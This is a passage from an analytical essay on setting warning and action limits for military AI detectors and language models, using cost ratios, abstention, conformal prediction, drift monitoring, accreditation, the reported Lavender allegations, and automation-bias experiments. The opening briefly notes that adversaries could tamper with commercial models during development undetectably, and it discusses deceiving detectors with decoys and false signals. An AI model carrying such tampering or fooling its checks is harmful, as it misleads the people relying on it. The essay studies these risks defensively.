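Unlike ice in a carburettor, an opponent may learn how a detector's limits work. If he discovers that analysts disregard its results when it snows, he can wait for snow before moving his launchers. He can also set off warnings on purpose, for example by covering a harmless valley with smoke every morning until analysts stop paying attention. Or he can use good decoys, which may set off no warning at all. Toh and Ayoub add that adversaries could exploit weaknesses in the training and development of commercial models, much of which takes place outside the military's own security systems. If an opponent tampered with a model there, tests might not reveal it.

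Navigation has the same problem, since opponents interfere with satellite signals. Crude jamming is usually detectable, because the receiver loses signals or its error bound grows. But a careful forger can send a full set of false signals that agree with each other, and a receiver that checks only for disagreement may accept them. Warning limits can therefore protect users well against accidents and crude interference, but poorly against competent deception.

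An agency can make deception harder by keeping its limits secret. It can also look for patterns in the warnings. If most of them come from one valley on clear days, someone there may be causing them, which is worth knowing even if the detector's output is useless. Even with these measures, a green reading is not evidence that nobody is deceiving the machine, so the analyst has to consider that possibility separately.

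### A new version of the machine

A warning limit applies to the machine as tested. An engine can wear, but its design stays the same, whereas a supplier can replace a detector's software in an afternoon and the screen may look no different. Retraining the detector on snowy images could make its old snow limit needlessly strict. It could also make the detector worse in the desert, where the display would still show green under the old limit.

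The agency could attach each limit to a numbered version of the software and cancel the limit when the version changes. It would then need the supplier to agree not to change the software without notice, and someone with the authority to refuse an update until testers have repeated the main tests. This would be difficult with a language model that runs on the supplier's computers, unless the contract lets the agency keep a fixed version.

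Refusing updates can be dangerous too. In Ukraine, retraining restored the detection scores, and an agency that took six months to approve the new version would have spent that time using one that failed in snow. O'Connor points out that people can fix faulty software much faster than a flawed physical prototype. An agency could use that speed by releasing an urgent update under tight limits, with a person checking every output that matters, and relaxing the limits as test results arrive. It would keep the old version available in case the new one did worse.

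### Having something better to do

The final premise is that the user can act on a warning. When an engine gauge reaches red, the pilot can often reduce power to bring the reading back within limits. A pilot who loses satellite guidance on an approach can abandon the landing or use another navigation aid. An analyst can't stop the snow, and there may be no other images she can use.

She usually has some choices, though. At the warning limit, she could open the images herself or request a radar pass. At the action limit, she could leave the count out of her report and base the judgement on other sources. The agency should write these responses down in advance, as a flight manual does, because an analyst with a deadline will be tempted to decide that today's warning doesn't matter. It should also keep the number of indicators small. The FAA recommends the simplest adequate markings, and describes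 electronic displays that keep the yellow and red marks subdued until a reading reaches them. An analyst with 900 sites can't watch several gauges for each one, and people who see too many warnings tend to ignore them.

If the detector has passed its action limit, but the next radar pass is tomorrow morning and the minister must decide by six o'clock, the analyst can't get a better count in time. She can still tell the minister that she doesn't know how many tanks remain, which is more useful than a false report that half of them have left.

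## How warning limits on machine conclusions can be set

A warning limit has to be a number, and testing the detector is not enough to set it. An agency has to start with the decision and work out how reliable the machine's conclusion must be to support it. The same detection of a launcher can be reliable enough to send a patrol but far too weak to order an air strike, because a mistaken strike does more harm.

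### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that a flag is right. If a commander acts on it, his expected loss is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. If he ignores it, his expected loss is p × the cost of a miss. Acting is the better choice when

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to express them in money. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9, the limit is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. If a false alarm costs 99 and a miss costs 1, it is 99%. The launcher detector's flags are right 8.7% of the time where launchers are sparse and 91.3% of the time where they are dense, which gives these answers (the costs are invented):

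| Use of the flag | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Limit | Sparse region (8.7%) | Dense region (91.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the image | 1 | 999 | 0.1% | Act | Act |
| Send a patrol | 1 | 9 | 10% | Don't act | Act |
| Order a strike | 99 | 1 | 99% | Don't act | Don't act |

No single limit would be right for all three rows. A limit of 10% would permit strikes on flags that are wrong about one time in eleven, and a limit of 99% would stop analysts from opening images they should see.

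Whether to send the patrol is a close decision in the sparse region. When the analyst was unsure of the base rate, she could only estimate precision at between 9% and 32%, and most of that range is above the limit. She should tell the commander that the answer depends on how many launchers are in the region, because he would need to find that out.

Precision is also an average over all the flags. Flags that barely passed the detector's cut-off are less reliable than the rest, so a batch that is 91% right can contain a group that is right only half the time. To apply the limit flag by flag, the agency needs calibrated scores, or at least a separate precision figure for each band of scores.

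It is hard to measure the harm of a missed attack, but an agency that acts on flags has already weighed misses against false alarms, whether or not it wrote the weights down. If it acts whenever a flag is 90% likely to be right, it is treating a false alarm as no more than nine times as bad as a miss. Inferring this ratio from the agency's decisions at least lets someone dispute it.

For a strike, the cost rule can only be a minimum. American targeting doctrine, as Kane and Chaudhry describe it, also requires positive identification, an estimate of civilian harm weighed against military necessity, and a legal review. A flag that passes the 99% limit does not, by doing so, meet any of these requirements.

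### Letting the machine withhold an answer

Besides the two options discussed so far, the commander can often get a closer look at a case. Abstention means that the machine withholds its answer when its expected error is too high, and usually passes the case to a person. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, set out the trade-off between errors and withheld answers in 1970. In his rule, the machine withholds its answer when the probability of its best label is below 1 minus the ratio of the penalty for withholding to the penalty for an error. If the penalty for withholding is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the machine answers only when its best label has a probability of at least 90%.

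With separate costs for false alarms and misses, the same reasoning gives two limits:

- ignore the case if p < cost of checking ÷ cost of a miss
- act without checking if p > 1 − (cost of checking ÷ cost of a false alarm).

If a check carries a loss of 1, a false alarm 10 and a miss 50, the agency should ignore anything with a probability below 2%, act on anything above 90% and have a person check everything in between. A flag in the sparse region goes to a person, a flag in the dense region only just qualifies for action, and an unflagged tile in either region can be left alone. This assumes that the check always finds the truth. If the analyst sees only the same hazy image as the detector, the check is less useful than these limits imply.

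Engineers describe an abstaining system by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. An invented set of 1,000 labels shows how one trades against the other:

| Answer only if the score is at least | Labels given | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 40% | 2.0% |
| 0.80 | 700 | 32 | 70% | 4.6% |
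| 0.60 | 900 | 82 | 90% | 9.1% |
| No limit | 1,000 | 130 | 100% | 13.0% |

To set the limit, engineers run the detector on images with known contents, build a table like this one and choose the row with a tolerable error rate. The scores have to be higher for right labels than for wrong ones, and stay that way in use, but they don't have to be calibrated. Lehmann and colleagues found that such a limit would have stopped almost nothing under heavy simulated cloud.

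Abstention also creates work. An agency that chooses the 0.80 row has 300 labels for people to check. If they have time for only 100, the other 200 go unexamined, and a display that leaves those blank makes them look like places where nothing was found. The withheld cases are also the hard ones, such as vehicles under trees, where an enemy would put a launcher. The display should therefore show the number of unexamined cases beside the number of launchers.

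### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels, and makes the set long enough to contain the true one at a chosen rate. For an error rate of 10%, the steps are:

1. Engineers collect 999 images with known contents that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each one, they compute 1 minus the score that the detector gave to the true label. A high result means that the detector gave the truth little support.
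3. They sort the 999 results from smallest to largest and take the 900th, because (999 + 1) × 0.90 = 900.
4. For a new image, the software keeps every label whose result is no larger than that value.

If the 900th result is 0.85, the software keeps every label with a score of at least 0.15. A vehicle scored 0.60 for "launcher", 0.30 for "fuel lorry" and 0.10 for "bus" would get the set "launcher or fuel lorry". The agency can then define its warning limit as any set with more than one label.

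The guarantee comes from an argument about rank. If the new image comes from the same source as the old ones, the result for its true label is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This argument holds for any network. A poor detector produces longer sets, but they still contain the true label 90% of the time.

That rate is an average across all vehicles, so the error rate for one type can be much higher. Among 1,000 new vehicles, of which 50 are launchers, the sets could leave out the true label for 40 launchers and 60 other vehicles and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also does not apply separately to single-label sets, which an analyst would most like to use. If half the sets contain a single label and 90 of those 500 are wrong, while only 10 of the longer sets leave out the true label, the overall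 error rate is 10% but the rate among single-label sets is 18%.

Engineers can fix the first problem by using only launcher images to set a separate value for launchers. For a 10% error rate, this takes at least nine images, because the calculation requires the ninth smallest result and eight images give only eight. But a value based on nine images would be very unstable. Even with 999 images, the success rate for a particular calibration set will usually lie between about 88% and 92%, and with 99 it could range from about 83% to 95%.

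The 90% figure holds only if new images resemble the old ones. If engineers calibrated the system in summer and it has since snowed, new results are no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. The 90% figure then no longer holds, and nothing on the screen shows this. An opponent can also defeat the method with an inflatable decoy, because the system's sets can't contain a label that its designers never listed.

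### Images unlike the test images

An agency can try to catch such cases by monitoring the images themselves. One common method uses the list of numbers that the network computes from each image. Engineers store these lists for many familiar images and measure how far each new list is from its nearest neighbours in the store. They set a limit on this distance so that, for example, 99% of a separate batch of familiar images pass, and the software marks any image beyond the limit as unfamiliar.

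If the limit is set so that 1% of familiar tiles trigger a warning, 100,000 familiar tiles a day produce about 1,000 warnings. If another 50 tiles show something new and the method catches 40 of them, fewer than 4% of the warnings are worth an analyst's time. The daily share of tiles that trigger warnings is more useful than any individual warning. If that share is normally 1% and reaches 6% on the morning after a storm, something has changed across the whole area.

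The method assumes that unfamiliar images end up far from familiar ones, which can be untrue under heavy cloud. The detector can also be right about an unfamiliar image. For example, a newly painted hangar may set off the warning even though the aircraft beside it are as easy to recognise as ever.

An agency can detect some unfamiliar conditions without statistics. The Air Force targeting program failed after the sensor and viewing angle changed. An image's records normally include both, so a simple rule comparing them with the test conditions would have triggered a warning before the program produced any labels. An agency should probably write such rules first, because they need few resources and are easy to explain.

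### Drift

Each of these limits may have been right when it was set, but drift can make it wrong. Drift is the gradual or sudden loss of performance as the world comes to differ from a model's training data. The usual historical reference is *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, in which Vela and colleagues (2022) trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, then tracked their errors as the models aged. Performance degraded in 91% of cases. Some models got steadily worse, while others performed well for a long time and then failed abruptly.

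Those models mostly predicted numbers from tables, so the 91% isn't an estimate for image detectors or language models. More recent evidence, such as Maven's drop in performance in Ukraine and its recovery after retraining, is less systematic but closer to the task. It shows that such drops can be reversed in wartime, but not how often they happen. With language models, the model itself also changes. Kane and Chaudhry point out that security reviews examine a fixed configuration, and that a frontier model is often out of date before it is approved.

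An agency can monitor drift in the images a system receives, in its outputs and in its errors. Changes in the images show up within hours but may not affect accuracy. Changes in the outputs, such as a jump in the share of tiles flagged, show up just as fast but may reflect a real event, such as the enemy moving its launchers. Changes in the errors matter most, but detecting them requires checking the outputs against known answers.

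The agency can test the detector on images of its own equipment, for which it already knows the right answers. Suppose it parks launchers on training grounds and collects 200 new images of them every week. With a hit rate of 95%, the detector should miss about ten. The agency would set a warning limit at 17 misses and an action limit at 20, using control-chart lines at two and three standard deviations. If the hit rate hasn't changed, chance alone will cause a warning in about one week in 40. If it has fallen to 80%, the detector will miss about 40 launchers and pass both limits in the first week.

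A smaller decline is harder to catch. With a hit rate of 92%, there is about a 43% chance of a warning in any one week and an 18% chance of reaching the action limit. The agency might go a month without knowing about the decline. If 50 of the 200 images show the same field on the same foggy morning, the misses will cluster and the limits should be wider.

Ish and colleagues recommend that each review check whether people still use the system as its designers intended and with the same resources, as well as checking the error rate. A detector bought to help analysts choose images may be supplying coordinates to a targeting staff two years later. Even if its error rate is unchanged, a warning limit based on the effort of opening an image would be far too low.

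### Language models that may decline to answer

A language model can abstain by saying that it doesn't know, but developers have rarely rewarded models for doing so. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that models guess because training and testing reward guessing. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones.

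Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of existing tests instead of adding new tests for hallucination. Each question would state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, so the expected score from answering is

p − 9 × (1 − p)

which is positive only when p is above 0.9. This is the cost rule again, with a false alarm nine times as bad as a miss. An agency could use the same scoring to test a model before buying it, with a threshold that suits the work.

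A model instructed to answer only above a stated confidence threshold may not follow that instruction. It might decline more often when told that mistakes have serious consequences, but decline the wrong questions or apply the wrong threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) draws this distinction in its title. An agency could test compliance by asking the same questions with stated thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. As the threshold rises, coverage (the share of questions answered) should fall and the accuracy of the answers should rise. If the model declines the same questions every time, the stated threshold is having no effect.

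Engineers can leave the model unchanged and have a separate program decide whether to show its answer, instead of training the model to decline. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) did this with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. On a set of trivia questions, the separate program showed more answers than a calibrated confidence filter did, and a smaller share of them were wrong. The paper does not claim that this gain amounts to reliable abstention on other sets of questions, which are the ones that matter to an agency.

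A confidence threshold can also miss mistakes on questions that have no answer. If an analyst asks which brigade relieved the garrison at a river crossing when no brigade did, the model may name the same brigade every time, with high confidence. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) sorted a model's responses to a set of test questions into right answers, wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions. It found that the signal that separates right answers from wrong ones doesn't separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. So the software needs a separate check for whether the question can be answered before it looks at the confidence of the answer.

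The main test of a model's ability to decline unanswerable questions is AbstentionBench, released in 2025. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes it as 20 datasets covering six reasons why a question may be unanswerable, such as a missing premise, with answerable questions mixed in so that a model can't do well by always declining. According to *EARS* (2026), the benchmark showed that even strong reasoning models frequently answer when they should abstain. Those were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but greater general ability doesn't seem to bring steady improvement. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that larger models, and models with more reinforcement learning, were not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions. The paper's own 3-billion-parameter model matched or beat much larger ones after it was trained to decline such questions and say what information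 was missing.

A benchmark score doesn't carry over directly to an analyst's work, because the mix of questions is different. In the sample that *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* used, 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable. If a model declined 80% of the unanswerable questions and 10% of the answerable ones, about 13% of its refusals on that sample would be mistaken. If only 5% of an analyst's questions were unanswerable, about 70% of the refusals would be mistaken, and she would soon learn to rephrase a question until the model answered.

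### Limits declared in advance

Most of these methods need records that a developer has but an analyst doesn't. The best-known way to pass them on is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). This short document accompanies a trained model and describes its intended uses, uses to avoid, the test data, and performance under each relevant condition. A good card for a launcher detector would give hit rates for each season, sensor and type of terrain.

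A model card describes a model's operating envelope but doesn't stop analysts from using the model outside it. An analyst on a night shift is unlikely to remember that page three of the card excludes viewing angles beyond 30 degrees. Software can check the angle for her if someone has written that limit as a rule. Cards also contain only what developers choose to report, and developers of satellite-imagery models have tended to leave out score calibration.

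Accreditation adds an outside examiner. In August 2024, NGA, the US imagery agency, announced a pilot scheme, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). Whitworth, then NGA's director, told reporters that AGAIM would provide "a standardized evaluation framework", according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). He tied the scheme to positive identification and said a mistake could mean an apology on behalf of the nation. In its own announcement, NGA (2024) stated more narrowly that accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness" of a program's development and test procedures.

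Approving a developer's test procedures gives an examiner good reason to believe the developer's figures, but it doesn't show that the detector will work in the place and conditions where it is now being used. Aircraft certification also sets operating limits, which are marked by red lines on the gauges. NGA's public descriptions of AGAIM mention no equivalent limit for detectors, such as a maximum snow cover.

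The scheme was still growing in 2026. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reported in May that the agency had launched an "accreditation campaign", inviting companies to put their computer vision models through a 90-day process. Accreditation could help firms compete for contracts, which gives them a reason to take part and perhaps also to tune their models to the examination. Since the first two models passed, the agency has not published a new total or the pass rates that would show how demanding the process is. Meanwhile, use has grown. In *National Security Space Programs*, NGA's deputy director, Markham (2026), told a House subcommittee in March that Maven had more than 30,000 active users and that tools for tasks such as change detection now do about 30% of basic analytic work.

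The word "accreditation" can mislead, because the Pentagon also uses it for a security review. Kane and Chaudhry explain that this review, for an authority to operate, checks whether a program would endanger the network that hosts it. It can take 12 to 18 months, and a model can pass without anyone measuring how often it is right. They propose making security approval faster and provisional, but keeping a separate test of capability that nobody may relax. An analyst who hears that a tool is accredited should ask whether it has passed the security review, the capability test or both.

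In Britain, Hughes and colleagues recommended a two-level scheme in 2024. A central programme would ensure that models meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and that they come with a record of known bias and what developers have done about it. Each organisation would then test a model on its own problem, and the central programme would accredit the organisation's testing procedures. The final test would therefore be close to the conditions of use, whereas NGA's announcement does not specify whether its tests would be. But an office eager for a tool would also be assessing it, and accrediting the office's procedures only partly removes that conflict of interest. There is no public sign that the government had set up the scheme by late 2026, though agencies may have adopted parts of it privately.

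### Who may move a limit

A limit is most inconvenient in a crisis, when a commander wants an answer before the testers have finished.

The cost rule suggests how to divide authority over a limit on action, because the limit combines a judgement about how bad each kind of error is with a measurement of how often the machine is right. The commander is entitled to change the judgement. If war breaks out and a missed launcher becomes 49 times as bad as a wasted patrol, the limit for sending a patrol should fall from 10% to 2%, and he can order that change. His orders don't affect how often the detector is right, so testers who don't report to him, and whose careers don't depend on the number of targets he finds, should determine the error rates and the conditions in which they hold.

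American policy in 2026 moved much of this authority towards people who want faster adoption. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by law, and called for new frontier models to be adopted within 30 days of release. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars but didn't name an office to carry it out. The Pentagon's operational test office had lost about half its staff the year before. Fast waivers can bring a better detector into use sooner, but a board created to remove barriers isn't well placed to decide which barriers are warning limits.

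The most serious public allegations about a moving limit concern Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. In April 2024, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army approved wide use of the lists after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. The officers also said that the score needed for a strike wasn't fixed, and according to one of them, the army attacked at a lower threshold on days with too few targets. The magazine's investigation reported that a reviewer might spend about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

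The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one, and that its information systems were merely tools for analysts. It also said that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the criteria in international law and the military's directives. The officers were anonymous and the military has released no records that would settle the matter, so outsiders can't establish how anyone used the system.

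If the allegations are accurate, each of the three practices defeats a safeguard. If the random sample had 300 names and 30 errors, the true error rate would probably be between about 7% and 13%, so roughly 2,400 to 5,000 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked. But the estimate depends on how the reviewers determined who was a militant. If they consulted the same intelligence that Lavender used, they would have repeated some of its mistakes.

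The estimate also applies only to the threshold in use when the sample was drawn, because lowering the threshold adds weaker cases. Suppose 10,000 names score above the original threshold and 10% of them are wrong. If a lower threshold adds another 5,000 names, of which 40% are wrong, the number of wrong names rises from 1,000 to 3,000, and the error rate for the whole list doubles to 20%. After any change of threshold, no one should quote the old figure, and a new sample should be drawn with extra names from just above the new threshold.

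A human reviewer who only confirms that a target is male will catch only the women on the list. At 20 seconds per name, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If an agency intends human review to be a real limit, it has to specify what the reviewer must establish and from which independent source, then plant known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch.

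By the cost rule, acting on a list that is 90% right implies that killing a person marked by mistake is less than nine times as bad as leaving a militant alive. Few governments would say this in public, which is a good reason to write the ratio down before anyone uses the list.

### A warning card for one detector

These methods can fit on a single card, provided that the card covers one detector and one claim. Take the launcher detector and the claim "there are no launchers in this valley", which a convoy commander will use to choose his road. (All the figures that follow are invented.)

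A needless detour costs him 1 unit and an ambush would cost 19, so he should take the detour if the chance of a launcher is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. From other intelligence, the analyst puts the chance at 20% before looking at the images. The satellites have covered the whole valley and the detector has found no launcher. What that is worth depends on the hit rate, which falls as snow builds up:

| Snow cover | Hit rate in tests | Chance that a launcher is there, though none was found |
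|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 90% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 85% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 75% | 5.9% |

The chance passes 5% when the hit rate drops below about 79%, which happens somewhere between 20% and 30% snow cover. The testers set the action limit at 20% to be safe. They measured an 85% hit rate at 20% snow cover, but from only 200 images, so the true rate could be as low as 80%, which is still just above the threshold.

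**Launcher detector, version 4.2. Claim: "no launchers in this valley", for convoy routes. Void after any software update, or if the prior chance of a launcher is above 20%.**

| Quantity | Warning limit | Action limit | Response | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow cover, from the weather service | 10% | 20% | Warning: open every tile along the road. Action: withdraw the claim and request a radar pass | Head of testing |
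| Viewing angle from vertical | 25° | 30°, the edge of the tests | Warning: ask for a steeper image. Action: don't use the image | Collection manager |
| Share of tiles unlike the test images | 2% | 5% | Warning: open 50 of the unlike tiles. Action: withdraw the claim until engineers find the cause | Chief engineer |
| The agency's own launchers missed, out of 200 images a week | 17 | 20 | Warning: repeat the test within two days. Action: suspend the detector for this claim | Head of testing |

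The commander is responsible for the ratio of 1 to 19, and his name goes beside it on the card. The card doesn't protect him against a good decoy or a launcher hidden in a barn, because neither would change any of the four quantities.

Suppose snow cover reaches 30% on the evening the convoy has to leave. The claim is past its action limit, so the analyst withdraws it, and no radar pass is available until morning. The commander replies that the troops at the far end are short of medical supplies, so a detour now costs him 3 units instead of 1. His limit rises to 3 ÷ 22, or about 14%. The head of testing confirms that 30% is the deepest snow in the tests and that the hit rate there was 75%, which puts the chance of a launcher at about 6%. The commander can reasonably take the valley road, and the log will show that he changed the cost of a detour, not the snow limit. If snow cover had been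 40%, the head of testing would have had no hit rate to give, and the commander would have had to decide using the 20% chance he started with.

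## How people respond to machine conclusions and warnings

A warning card works only if people follow it. The convoy commander who changed the cost of a detour and left the snow limit alone was a hypothetical example. In experiments, people follow wrong advice, reject helpful advice, and stop responding to alarms that are usually false. Most participants were students, pilots or members of the public, and very few were intelligence analysts.

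### What practitioners and officials trust

In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) asked intelligence practitioners about incidents in which they had gained or lost trust in an AI tool. The tool's performance and explainability came up most often, and most incidents involved at least two factors. Other people also affected trust, including those who built the tool and those who used its results. For example, an analyst may distrust a detector because a colleague was once embarrassed by relying on it.

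These are recollections, with no check on whether each tool deserved the trust it gained or lost. Explainability is a doubtful reason to trust a tool if its explanations are only fluent. Readers in Steyvers's experiments grew more confident when explanations were longer, even though the longer explanations were no more accurate. MITRE's *Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering* (2023) warns that people will refuse or work around a tool they don't trust, however well it performs.

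In *The Role of Trust and Automation in an Intelligence Analyst Decisional Guidance* (2018), Hoye, Caylor and colleagues gave 458 participants three simulated intelligence tasks and an automated aid that marked up the text in one of three styles, assigned at random. People who trusted the aid more performed better, whichever style they had. Because the researchers assigned the style of markup but not the level of trust, the experiment doesn't show that agencies would improve performance by raising trust. People who found the tasks easy may have come to trust the aid because they were doing well. The researchers' summary of the experiment also doesn't describe the participants as analysts, so the results may not apply to intelligence staff.

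Hughes and colleagues ran a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an invented crisis, with 16 senior British officials. The scenario concerned election security, and the officials received assessments that supposedly drew on a machine-learning classifier. They examined these far more closely than they normally would other intelligence. All were uncomfortable with a model nobody could interpret, and they wanted its output backed up by open or secret reporting that a person could follow. They trusted AI more to identify that something had happened than to explain why. They thought its output could start an investigation but couldn't justify high-stakes action by itself.

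That was reasonable, because the classifier was fictitious and had no track record. But the exercise had no correct answer, so it can't show whether the officials' trust was calibrated or merely low. The officials also knew that researchers were watching, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge may have changed their behavior. The preference for events over causes is a rough guide at best, since the Air Force program that was right about a quarter of the time was only identifying missiles.

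The demand for corroboration is sounder, provided the second source is independent. Hughes and colleagues warn about anchoring, in which people give too much weight to the first thing they hear. If a machine's report of an imminent attack reaches a minister first, it may keep influencing him after human analysts have judged the risk to be lower. It may also influence the analysts, which would make their agreement with it weak corroboration.

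### Wrong advice about aircraft

Researchers can more easily measure whether people follow a machine when it is wrong if the task has a known right answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. People had seven or ten seconds to look, and part of the aircraft was hidden. After most answers, a teammate offered advice, and people could change their answers. The researchers described the teammate as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing.

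People with the least background in AI had about a 20% chance of switching answers after getting the AI's advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The curve is plausible, but its far end is based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions on AI correctly. Switching also doesn't necessarily show over-reliance. In the practice rounds, respondents identified 53% of the aircraft correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It makes sense for someone who is nearly guessing to defer to an extensively tested teammate. Respondents had no way of knowing that the researchers had made about half of the advice wrong.

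Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for factors such as practice scores and background in AI.

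Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested teammate as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). Whether the teammate was a person or a machine made little difference, so the pattern is close to calibrated trust.

Kahn and colleagues found no such difference in the rejection of good advice. They report that cadets rejected it in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them readier to accept good advice. But these rates may include trials that should have been excluded. The paper describes keeping only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, which should have removed many of them. Yet it has 516 trials for the cadets, close to the 524 or so expected before any were removed, given five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions. The public's total of 1,592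 is also close to the expected 1,560. If nothing was removed, a cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly, and whose AI teammate agreed, would count as having rejected its advice. The 45% would then be a poor measure of how often people turn down help they need.

The result on wrong advice holds despite this problem, but its cause is unclear. Cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the public, and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets were also students who had not spent months relying on a detector.

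People have died both when crews relied on a mistaken system and when they rejected a correct one. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents with Patriot missile batteries in 2003, which killed three people after the system misidentified aircraft and crews followed an established practice of favouring its automated settings. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the airliner correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

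### Obeying an alarm and relaxing in silence

In the aircraft experiments, people either received advice or decided alone, so the experiments couldn't test how people respond when a machine fails to give a warning it should have given. Most missed launchers would reach an analyst this way, in tiles the detector hadn't flagged. Automation researchers call acting on a flag "compliance" and trusting the absence of one, as when an analyst leaves an unflagged tile unopened, "reliance", a narrower sense of the word than usual.

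Obeying an alarm makes sense when its precision is high, and relaxing while it is silent makes sense when few unflagged cases are real. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined results from earlier experiments in which people used an alarm while doing another task. People obeyed more alarms without checking them as precision rose, relaxed more as silence became more dependable, and checked more when the machine did worse. So people respond to reliability in the right direction. They seemed to react more strongly to misses than to false alarms, though the difference could be due to chance.

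It is less clear how much false alarms also make people distrust a machine's silence, or how much misses make them distrust its alarms. Schuler describes a 2007 experiment by Dixon and colleagues with two aids that were each right 60% of the time. One only missed real problems, and people relaxed less when it was silent. The other only raised false alarms, and people obeyed its alarms less and also relaxed less when it was silent. People using this second aid did worse at their other task than people who had no aid. This suggests that false alarms do more harm, because they give people a reason to distrust everything the machine does.

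A study from the same year suggests the opposite. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots watching for other aircraft did better with an alarm that produced four false alarms for every miss than with one that produced equal numbers of each, perhaps because a pilot can dismiss a false alarm with a glance at the traffic display. An agency can't assume that a false launcher alarm is as easy to dismiss, since an analyst may need an hour and another satellite pass to rule one out.

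### When people stop listening

The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to ignore an alarm that is often false. Schuler describes four experiments in which Manzey and colleagues studied it in 2014 using a simulated chemical plant. They changed only how common faults were and kept the alarm's ability to distinguish faults from normal operation constant. Precision therefore ranged from 10% to 90%, much as the launcher detector's precision varies between the sparse and dense regions.

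When participants could not check the alarms, many ignored most of them at low precision, and some ignored almost all. They ignored far fewer when they could look up the state of the plant, even when checking took more effort. But when the researchers made the other task more demanding, participants began ignoring alarms again. Giving an analyst access to the raw image should therefore help, but not if her workload is too heavy for her to check it, as when she has 900 sites to review by evening.

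Extra gauges can cause the same problem. Suppose a detector gets worse in one week out of 50, and a gauge always detects this but also gives a false warning in one week out of 40. About 45% of its warnings are then real. If an agency adds three more gauges with the same false alarm rate and independent errors, it will see a false warning in nearly one week out of ten, and only about 17% of the weeks with a warning will involve a real decline. The extra gauges make warnings less reliable without catching any more declines, so an agency should add a gauge only if it catches failures that the others miss.

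### The 70% rule

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 35 results from 20 studies that compared people using a diagnostic aid with people working alone. Schuler reports that the aids helped more than they hurt when they were right more than about 70% of the time. Below that, people did worse than if they had done the task by hand. Reliability explained less than half (41%) of the variation between results.

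Later work has made the figure harder to apply. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at around 75%, and observe that people may keep depending on an aid below it even when they would do better to ignore its advice. Schuler points out that the original analysis didn't consider whether people could check the alarm, and Manzey's experiments show how much being able to check changes their response. The original analysis also used overall reliability, which combines false alarms and misses. The launcher detector classifies about 99% of tiles in the sparse region correctly, far above either threshold, but more than nine in ten of its flags are false.

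The break-even point must also depend on how accurate the person is without the aid. An aid that is right 75% of the time could help someone who is right 60% of the time, but could easily mislead an expert who is right 90% of the time. An agency can be suspicious of a detector that falls below 70%, but it shouldn't treat 70% as a pass mark.

### When two are worse than one

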